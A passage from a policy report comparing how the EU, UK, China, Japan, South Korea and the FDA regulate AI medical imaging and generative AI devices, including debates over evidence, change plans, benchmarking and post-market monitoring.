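The grace period makes sense for a scanner, which a factory may produce unchanged for years. For software, it discourages improvement, as does the transition to the EU MDR. A company that retrains its model in September 2028 may have to bring the whole product into line with the AI Act, while a competitor that keeps an older, less accurate model unchanged does not. The Act exempts changes that the maker defined at the first conformity assessment, but this does not help a product that has never been assessed under the Act.

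### How lawmakers settled the overlap

Device makers wanted to deal with one law instead of two. The AI Act sorts the product laws it relies on into two lists, Section A and Section B. Its high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, which include medical devices, but apply to products in Section B, such as aircraft, only when the EU writes them into the law for that sector.

In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move everything in Section A to Section B, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* reports. MedTech Europe, a trade group representing device makers, defended this position in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*. It argued that Parliament had not deleted or weakened the requirements for medical devices and was only changing how to apply them.

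The Council, which represents national governments, did not accept the change for medical devices. Under the deal of 7 May, only machinery moved to Section B. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe attributes the machinery exemption to sustained pressure from Germany and says the outcome was not what it had sought. In the European Parliament's final vote, 423 members were in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

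Medical devices got weaker relief. The Commission can limit specific AI Act duties where device law already gives equal or better protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. These include duties on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and quality systems. A maker can also incorporate the AI Act's quality requirements into the quality system it already runs for the EU MDR.

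How much this helps depends on acts the Commission has to adopt by August 2027. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three. In the worst case, a manufacturer would not learn until February 2028 which duties it can ignore, six months before they apply. A careful company will have to prepare for all of them, so some of the savings will come too late for the first products.

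Legal scholars disagree more about the value of the delay than about the delay itself. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". This seems a little harsh for medical devices, because the combined review and the power to remove duplicates are real changes, although neither has yet saved a device maker any work.

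### The proposal to revise the EU MDR

The question of the two lists is still open because a second bill also covers it. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the EU MDR and the parallel regulation on laboratory tests. The proposal's full title, quoted by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), includes a change to the AI Act's list of product laws. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) explains that this would move medical devices from Section A to Section B, a change the Council refused in May.

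According to EPR's *European Commission proposes a Regulation to simplify rules*, the proposal's other main elements include time limits for notified body assessments, more scientific and regulatory advice for companies, and a larger role for the European Medicines Agency. The Commission also wants to let manufacturers agree change plans with their notified bodies in advance, and to replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews. Its proposed rewording of Rule 11 would put some software in a lower class.

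As of December 2026 none of this is law. The European Parliament's health committee approved its version on 3 December, largely keeping the Commission's proposal but with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 8 December the member states' health ministers adopted the Council's position. Pharma Deutschland's *MDR-Reform* reports that Germany, France and Denmark had wanted to end recertification completely, but that the ministers' position would keep it for high-risk products. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on one text.

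The case for lighter duties rests partly on company size. About 90% of Europe's more than 38,000 medical technology companies are small or medium-sized, and a small one may have no staff to spare for a second certification. Germany, France and Denmark estimated that abolishing recertification would save about €227 million a year. That is only about 0.13% of the roughly €170 billion European market, but the cost falls unevenly. A firm with one product and modest sales may stop selling it rather than pay for another review.

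Supporters can also argue that a fixed five-year review is badly timed for software. A company may release several retrained versions in that period, and reviewing each significant change would be more useful than reviewing the version on sale when the certificate expires.

The TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, warned on the day of the committee vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from these checks, so it has a financial interest in keeping them. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), published by Health Action International, which has no such interest, argues that people will not adopt AI systems unless they trust them to be safe and reliable. If hospitals stop trusting the CE mark, they will have to do more testing themselves or buy fewer devices.

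The two sides are partly arguing about different changes. Deadlines for notified bodies and advance change plans would save time without removing a check, and there is little reason to oppose them if the notified bodies have enough staff. Lowering the class of diagnostic software is riskier. If an edit to Rule 11 moved a product down to class I, the product would lose its outside review and, because the AI Act's definition of high-risk depends on that review, most of its high-risk duties as well.

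Moving devices to Section B could work if equivalent AI requirements were added to device law in time. For machinery, lawmakers ordered the Commission to add such requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, to avoid a gap. The same deadline for medical devices would address much of the TÜV-Verband's objection. Without one, manufacturers could spend years with no rules on training data from either the AI Act or device law.

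### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before the EU MDR applied, and Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002 based on the older directives. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. Under the 2002 regulations, manufacturers can still put much diagnostic software in class I and certify it themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, plans to move many of these products to a higher class. Great Britain also accepts the CE mark, currently until mid-2030 for devices certified under the EU MDR, so many British hospitals use software that a European notified body has assessed.

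The MHRA has tightened its rules for devices already on sale. Since 16 June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had to run a monitoring system, with a written plan for each type of device, and report serious incidents faster. These rules cover AI devices but were not written specifically for them. The MHRA has also said it wants to let manufacturers agree plans for updates in advance, as the US does.

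In 2024 the MHRA set up the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies and the National Health Service to test how to regulate products that do not fit the existing rules well. The pilot included five technologies. One was software from Philips that writes the concluding section of a radiology report, and another was a service from Newton's Tree that monitors AI products in several hospitals for drift. The other three predicted severe episodes of lung disease, answered questions using clinical guidelines, and helped plan cancer care.

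The pilot produced findings on how to detect statements that a language model has invented, how much explanation a clinician needs, and how to monitor a product after sale. It did not authorise any products. In October 2025 the agency announced a second group of seven technologies, including note-taking software and tools for diagnosing cancer and eye disease.

The Airlock lets the regulator see problems before it writes rules about them. However, it covers only a dozen products, most of them chosen because they are unusual, so it can reveal gaps in the rules but cannot show how often ordinary CAD software fails.

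In September 2025 the MHRA launched the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new framework, which the government planned to publish in 2026. Alastair Denniston, an ophthalmologist and professor in Birmingham, was named chair. The commission first issued a call for evidence, which ran from 18 December 2025 to 2 February 2026. It asked whether the current rules are adequate, how to keep AI safe as it changes, and how to divide responsibility between makers, health services and clinicians.

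The last question is the most useful, since makers and hospitals in the US cannot agree on who should monitor performance. The NHS runs many of the hospitals that hold the diagnoses, so a rule requiring makers to monitor performance and hospitals to share data would be easier to carry out in Britain than in the US. But the commission can only recommend such a rule, because changing makers' duties requires new regulations.

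### China

China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) also sorts devices into three classes, with class III the highest. The class depends largely on whether the software gives a diagnostic conclusion. Under the classification catalogue that took effect in 2018, software is in class II if it offers only auxiliary information and no direct conclusion, and in class III if it automatically identifies a lesion and gives a clear diagnostic prompt.

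In 2021 the NMPA added guidance for AI. Software is in class III if doctors use its output to help make decisions and its algorithm is too new for its safety and effectiveness to be well established. If the same kind of algorithm only processes or measures data, the software is in class II. The nodule software would be in class III in China, IIa or IIb in Europe and II in the United States.

In China, provincial authorities review class II devices made in the country, and the NMPA reviews class III devices. Makers of class III diagnostic software have generally needed a clinical trial, often at several Chinese hospitals. In January 2020, Keya Medical received the first class III registration for AI software that analyses medical images. Its program estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans. Makers of software for diabetic retinopathy received class III registrations later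 that year, more than two years after FDA had put IDx-DR in its middle class.

China's rule on updates is unusually specific. Under the NMPA's 2022 review guideline, a change to the algorithm itself is normally a major update, and the maker must apply to change the device's registration. If the maker only adds training data, the update is major when the device's performance differs from the registered version's by a statistically significant amount.

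A statistical test is an odd way to decide whether a retrained model needs a new review, because the result depends on the number of cases. In the earlier example, the retrained nodule software was tested on 500 patients. It found 35 nodules that the old version had missed and missed 15 that the old version had found, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.005). With the same proportions in 100 patients, the counts would be seven and three, and the difference would not be significant. A company with a small test set could therefore release the same model without a new review, unless the reviewers insisted on a larger test set.

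### Japan

In Japan, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare approves higher-risk devices after the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) reviews them. Japan also has a distinctive system, IDATEN, for agreeing changes to devices in advance. It began in September 2020, more than two years before Congress put change plans into US law.

In Japan, a maker submits a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the authorities have confirmed the plan, the maker can make a change that follows it by notifying them beforehand, instead of applying for a new approval. Under a US plan, a maker can release a planned update without filing anything with the FDA. Japanese makers have slightly more paperwork, but the regulator knows that a new version is coming, which would help an investigator establish when a product changed.

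Japan has also tried approving software in two stages. If software performs reliably but its clinical value is not yet proven, its maker can get a first approval with limited claims, collect evidence in ordinary use, and then apply for broader claims. The maker therefore has sales to fund the study and a commercial reason to finish it. Lunde's proposal for outcome trials also tries to get studies funded and finished. How well the two-stage approach works depends largely on whether the authorities limit or withdraw a product when the second-stage evidence is poor.

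### South Korea

South Korea has a separate law for digital medical products, while other countries in this section fit AI software into laws written mainly for physical equipment. The Digital Medical Products Act took effect on 24 January 2025, and the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety administers it. It covers digital medical devices, including AI software, along with drugs combined with digital devices and, since January 2026, some products that support health without being medical devices.

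A separate act lets the ministry set classes, test requirements and quality standards for software directly. It also covers cybersecurity and the evaluation of products in actual use. Makers need permission for important changes, but the ministry can accept simpler procedures for minor ones. On the day the act took effect, the ministry published guidance on reviewing medical devices that use generative AI, which was among the first such guidance from any regulator.

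South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lists medical devices among the areas of "high-impact" AI. Korean manufacturers therefore face overlapping rules despite having a separate law for their devices, which raises a question similar to the one in the EU about which duties are duplicated.

### International principles

In October 2021, the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the regulators of the US, the EU, the UK, China, Japan and South Korea, adopted its own version of ten principles in January 2025. Under these principles, makers should use data that represent the intended patients, keep training and test data separate, test the clinician and the software as a team, and monitor models in use. The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA also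 published five principles on change plans in 2023.

Manufacturers can ignore these documents without breaking the law, and regulators that belong to the forum do not have to adopt them. A principle in them becomes binding only when a government writes the same idea into its own rules, as the EU did with representative data in the AI Act, or when a reviewer refuses a product because its test fell short of a legal requirement that the principle describes.

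The principles also contain no numbers, so two regulators can both ask for representative test data while one accepts ten positive cases of a rare finding and the other wants 100. The principles can still save makers some work, because a company that keeps its test set separate from its training data and records who is in it will have much of what any of these regulators wants to see. But the company still has to apply in each market, because no forum document allows a device cleared by the FDA to be sold in Seoul or Beijing. Great Britain accepts the CE mark because British law provides for it.

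## Foundation models and software that covers many diseases

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. In radiology, the data might be millions of scans and the radiologists' reports on them. The model first learns what healthy and diseased organs tend to look like. The developer can then train it to detect a particular disease with far fewer labelled examples than a model built from scratch would need.

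Testing costs about as much as before, because each finding on a US label still needs its own test cases and accuracy figures. A company whose model recognises hundreds of findings may therefore sell a US product that reports only a handful.

### False alarms add up

Software that looks for many findings at once is also more likely to give a healthy patient a false alarm, which separate tests of each finding do not reveal. If the specificity for each of k findings is s, and the errors are independent, the share of healthy patients who get at least one false alarm is 1 − sᵏ.

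| Specificity for each finding | 1 finding | 10 findings | 100 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

One blurred image can set off several alarms, so real errors overlap and the true shares would be lower. But a specificity of 90%, slightly better than Scaida's, would still make a product with 100 findings useless. Its maker needs to report how many healthy patients get at least one alarm, as well as the accuracy for each finding.

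### Two broad models behind narrow labels

Aidoc builds triage products on a foundation model it calls CARE. The first one FDA cleared, in early 2025, flagged only suspected rib fractures on CT. A later one covers more than ten acute findings on CT scans of the body.

The maker of a triage product that flags several findings in effect has to run a standalone test for each one, with its own positive scans, expert readings and pass mark. The tests can share some cases, because a scan that shows appendicitis can serve as a negative case for a blocked bowel.

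The developer of a model like this could probably train it to outline the fracture or describe it in words, but the triage category allows neither.

DeepHealth's chest X-ray software is instead a CADe product. This category suits a broad model because one kind of output, a mark on the image, can cover many diseases. The software would need authorisation for diagnosis if it also named the disease.

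A good overall sensitivity could hide poor detection of one abnormality, such as a collapsed lung, just as it can hide a failure on one brand of scanner. A hospital would need the results for each type of abnormality to see the problem.

When a company builds several products on one model, retraining the shared part to improve detection of appendicitis may also change the output for rib fractures. The company then has to retest every product that receives the new version, or keep the older products on the old version.

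### Software that writes reports

Several companies now want their software to write the first draft of the radiologist's report. FDA is lenient towards software that summarises a radiologist's own findings, but this leniency does not cover software that analyses the scan.

A draft report is harder to test than an alert, because two reports can use different words and mean the same thing, while a one-word error can be dangerous. If a draft places a small pneumothorax on the right instead of the left, a surgeon could put a tube into the wrong side of the chest. That error would barely lower a score based on how closely the draft's wording matches a radiologist's report, so the maker has to break each draft into separate statements and check them against a reference standard.

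A draft also contains negative statements. Unlike a missing triage alert, a statement that the lungs are clear gives the radiologist an answer, so she may look less carefully. Errors accumulate here too. If drafts contain 20 statements each, every statement has a 99% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, about 18% of drafts will contain at least one mistake.

Radiologists are supposed to correct these mistakes before they sign the report. A reader study can show whether they do, if experts check the signed reports and the drafts contain errors at roughly the rate the software makes them.

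### What a breakthrough designation means

In November 2026 Harrison.ai received a breakthrough designation from FDA for software that drafts radiology reports. According to MedTech Dive, Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners already had designations for features that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, and Modella AI had one for a tool that analyses pathology images together with clinical data. The Congressional Research Service reports that FDA also designated RecovryAI's app for patients in March 2026.

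The designation is for devices that could treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively than existing options. The device must also meet one of several criteria, such as having no approved alternative. The maker gets more contact with reviewers during development and priority review when it files. FDA needs only a reasonable expectation that the device will deliver the benefit, so it can grant the designation before the maker has finished its main study.

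A designated product still needs authorisation before it can be sold, and FDA holds it to the same legal standard as other devices. FDA has designated more than a thousand devices, and most have not reached the market. Harrison.ai's designation mainly shows that the agency considers report drafting worth some of its reviewers' time.

### Whether FDA has authorised a generative device

The Congressional Research Service found no authorised generative device in June 2026. In September a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that this was still true, although FDA had by then authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. DeepHealth's clearance is consistent with this, because its foundation model marks X-rays and does not generate text or images.

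The one case that is hard to classify is UpDoc, whose software follows up with patients between visits. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc's clearance of 23 December 2025 as evidence that a narrow language model function supervised by a clinician can be cleared through a 510(k). Innolitics also describes the product as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, meaning that fixed rules determine the clinical decisions. Whether UpDoc counts as a generative device depends on whether one considers the device to be the interface or the protocol. The department's statement implies that officials do not count it as one.

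Generative products can still reach patients without authorisation. FDA's TEMPO pilot exempts some companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data in real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice. Dexcom added generative wellness advice to its glucose sensors in 2024 and said it did not need to file anything. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that many companies are staying with unregulated functions until FDA clarifies what it wants, because no one wants to go first.

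### FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper that sets no policy but includes 26 questions for the public. According to the accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not tell makers what evidence to submit. FDA leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

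FDA starts from the premise that a language model can receive almost any input and produce almost any output. Devices are usually tested on a representative sample, but the agency is concerned that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be "too large for such testing ..." (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

**The two risk axes.** FDA would rate each function by what it does and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the activity axis:

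- information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a risk score for a future heart attack
- information that does direct action, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care
- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action.

The other axis runs from limited to severe consequences. In FDA's examples, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy rates low and advice on adjusting insulin rates high, although both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke.

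FDA would look at what the software does in practice. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make directive advice less directive. A conversation can begin with general information and drift towards instructions, so FDA would assess how realistic conversations develop. It is also considering a higher rating for software that patients use themselves and for functions whose output users cannot check, such as measurements. FDA would count sending either too many or too few people to hospital as a harm.

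A draft radiology report is hard to place on this grid because it may mention both mild arthritis, where an error hardly matters, and a possible tumour, where an error could be fatal. FDA could rate the whole product by its most dangerous statement, but FDA would then require strong evidence even for trivial findings. Rating each finding separately would bring back much of the work the new approach is meant to avoid.

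Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA also does not explain how the grid relates to the three device classes, how much evidence each region would require, or which generative functions are devices.

FDA is considering a benchmarking approach that it compares to how doctors qualify, with exams first and supervised practice afterwards. The exam would be a large set of tests that don't involve patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and FDA would choose among them based on the device's use and risk.

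| Group | What the device should do | What a test might include |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognise emergencies and escalate | A case that worsens during the conversation |
| Safety | Stay within its scope | Attempts to trick it, and harmless requests it should not refuse |
| Safety | Admit uncertainty | Contested or outdated medical information |
| Proficiency | Know the medicine | Current guidelines and drug interactions |
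| Proficiency | Gather information | Cases where it is tempting to settle on a diagnosis too early |
| Proficiency | Handle numbers | Doses by weight, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Proficiency | Communicate | Users who read poorly or trust the software too much |
| Generalisability | Give stable answers | Repeated runs and reworded questions |
| Generalisability | Work for different groups | Dialects, accents and demographic groups |
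| Agentic | Carry out several steps safely | Tool errors, and a human check before irreversible actions |

The maker would set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance, then test the finished device as customers will use it, not just the foundation model. FDA would require the experts who score the answers, and any language model used for scoring, to be independent of both the maker and the foundation model's developer. Public benchmarks have known problems, including contamination, where the model's training data included the test questions. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA is considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test sets, which would help if they kept the questions private.

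A high score can hide a complete failure on one disease. If an exam has 1,000 cases and five of them concern a torn aorta, a device that gets all five wrong loses only half a percentage point. Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that pass marks are hard to set in the first place, because makers derive them from a device's design requirements and FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for software whose output varies. Lenz also thinks that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which makers already do.

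**Clinical confirmation.** The second stage would test the device under real or realistic conditions. FDA describes five methods, and would not require a prospective study for every device:

- run it on real patient data from the past
- run it in a working clinic with its output hidden from the staff, which FDA calls shadow deployment
- let trained actors consult it as patients
- have clinicians judge its output on real cases
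- carry out a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial.

Shadow deployment would suit report drafting, because the software could draft a report for every scan while radiologists worked as usual, and experts could then examine where the drafts differed from the radiologists' reports. Shadow deployment would not show how radiologists behave once they see the drafts, so a maker would still need some kind of reader study.

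Often there is no single correct answer, and the FDA suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". These are quite different standards. A device that matches the median clinician may still be worse than half the clinicians who use it.

### More uncertainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The paper's most contentious idea is that FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at authorisation if the maker monitored it closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift.

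Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one population and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics prepares FDA submissions for such companies and proposed a similar trade to the agency in 2024, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its point about unpredictable failures is still good, especially for software with open-ended inputs.

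Monitoring detects errors only after they have reached patients, and rare errors take a long time to find. Suppose one draft report in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake. If clinicians review 300 randomly chosen drafts, they have a 26% chance of seeing at least one such mistake. They would need to review about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. If hospitals used 100,000 drafts in the meantime, about 100 would contain a dangerous mistake, and patients would depend on radiologists to catch the mistakes.

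FDA was sceptical of this kind of trade less than five months earlier, when it cited the limits of monitoring after sale in refusing Harrison.ai's petition. Lenz notes that older FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept such data. The trade seems reasonable where errors are mild and quickly visible, but for missed cancers, which may take years to be discovered, it would mostly delay the evidence.

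### Master files and models that change without notice

Many device makers will build on a foundation model from another company and may know little about how it was trained. FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily send the agency a confidential master file. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists possible contents, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results by subgroup and commitments about updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its submission without seeing the contents.

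The lawyer Brigid Bondoc, writing in MedTech Dive, compares this to a maker of gel capsules that wants to keep its recipe secret from the drug's manufacturer but can show it to FDA. A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, so the device maker would still have to prove that its own product works.

Model developers may choose not to submit a file to FDA. A company that sells a general model to millions of customers gains little from medical device makers, and FDA acknowledges that the incentive to disclose is limited. Device makers could give developers an incentive by choosing models that have a file.

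Updates are a more immediate problem. A device maker can lock its own software, but if that software calls a model on another company's servers, the other company can change the model without telling anyone. Innolitics has suggested rerunning a fixed test every night to detect such changes, and advises makers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of updates. A device maker would find it difficult to write a predetermined change control plan for such a model because it cannot say what will change. A contract that keeps the old version available until the maker has tested the new one would solve much of the problem.

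### What the comments asked for

The deadline for comments was 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500, with widely varying advice. They came from patients, health care providers and device companies, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a device needs, but opposes making them a new classification system. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, since two makers could otherwise place the same product differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage companies to design products around the boundary instead of the risk. It objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it, arguing that the risk depends on whether someone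 qualified checks the output before anyone acts on it.

The Chamber, which represents device makers and foundation model developers, rejects the idea of "competency" because it says this implies a human-like ability the software may not have. It asks instead for tests of specific tasks under the intended conditions of use, even though a general exam could open many uses to its members at once. It would define those tasks more broadly than a single disease, and one of its examples is recognising when a patient needs urgent care.

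Provider groups again wanted developers to take responsibility, on the grounds that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, as Vaidya reports.

Some of the disagreement predates the paper. After FDA's advisory committee discussed generative AI in November 2024, AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted FDA to update its pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Covington warns that formal policy may be months or years away. Until then, individual clearances will probably set the precedents, as they did for change control plans.

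### Claims, competence or institutions

The comments reflect a more basic disagreement about what a regulator should examine. A regulator could keep examining each claim on the label, test the device's general competence, or oversee the institution that builds and uses the model.

Testing each claim shows a doctor how often the software finds the disease she is worried about. The main objection is that this testing cannot keep up with the software. *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare*, a 2024 opinion article in the Harvard Business Review, argues that FDA's practice of requiring proof for very specific clinical purposes will not work for generative AI. Requiring proof of each claim can also waste useful information. Suppose software cleared only for rib fractures calculates a high probability of a lung tumour on the same scan. The maker cannot show the result to the radiologist,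 who may miss the tumour.

Defenders of the current approach can answer that nobody knows how often that tumour score is right until someone tests it, and that showing an untested score could send many healthy people for more scans. Makers can also restrict a product to a range of outputs small enough to test, as UpDoc's maker apparently has. This answer is convincing for products with a limited job, but less convincing for report drafting, because a draft that mentioned only the tested findings would leave the radiologist to write the rest.

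Testing a model's general competence would cover far more diseases for the same effort than testing it on each one. Doctors don't have to be tested on every disease before they treat patients, and several of the academic papers that FDA cites propose something similar for AI. But an exam is good evidence of a doctor's competence partly because human abilities are correlated. A radiologist who can recognise a rare lung disease can be trusted to notice a broken rib. A model may reliably recognise the lung disease and still miss the rib, so its exam score is weaker evidence of how it will perform on cases the exam left out.

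FDA's version partly answers this objection because it adds repeated and reworded questions, results by subgroup and a test in realistic use. A regulator could also require a pass in each dangerous category, so that good general knowledge could not make up for missed emergencies. These measures would catch common failures, but five exam cases of a rare disease would still provide little evidence of how well the software handles it.

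There is also a legal objection, because states license doctors and FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. However, FDA has authorised software that diagnoses without a clinician since IDx-DR in 2018, so a device is not outside the agency's authority merely because its work resembles a doctor's. That argument would be much harder to defend for an open-ended device that moved from diagnosis to treatment.

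The proposal to regulate by institution comes from Scott Gottlieb, who led FDA from 2017 to 2019, and concerns models built in academic medical centres. Under such a system, a regulator would check whether a centre has the staff, data and procedures to build and monitor its own models, instead of reviewing each model before use. The US already regulates clinical laboratories in a somewhat similar way. The government certifies and inspects the laboratory, which can then develop tests for its own patients.

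The approach has an advantage over Harrison.ai's petition, which also relied on the developer's record. An academic centre holds its patients' diagnoses, so it can measure how a model performs and switch it off the same day. RAPS reported that Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo called local governance "probably the most important thing" at FDA's 2024 advisory meeting. The ethicist Kellie Owens told MedTech Dive that centres such as NYU already scrutinise their AI tools closely.

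But even a good institution can build a model that performs poorly, and a hospital that has spent millions on one will be reluctant to find fault with it. Outside inspectors could reduce that risk by auditing a sample of models against confirmed diagnoses, but the audits would not show that a model works elsewhere. A model that works at a large teaching hospital may do worse at a rural clinic with older scanners and no team to notice the problem. The exemption would therefore have to end when the centre sold or gave the model to anyone else.

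Congress would probably have to change the law as well. While Gottlieb was commissioner, FDA began a pilot programme that tried to assess software companies instead of individual products. The agency ended it in 2022 and concluded that it would need new legal powers to run such a system.

For products sold to many hospitals, the best option is probably to test each dangerous finding separately and the rest together. FDA could require report-drafting software to meet a sensitivity target for each of, say, 20 findings that need urgent treatment, and to pass a broader test of whether its drafts are accurate and complete. This would spare FDA from deciding whether the software is competent in general, but the agency would still have to choose the 20 findings. Patients with an urgent finding that isn't on the list would have to rely on the radiologist to catch it.
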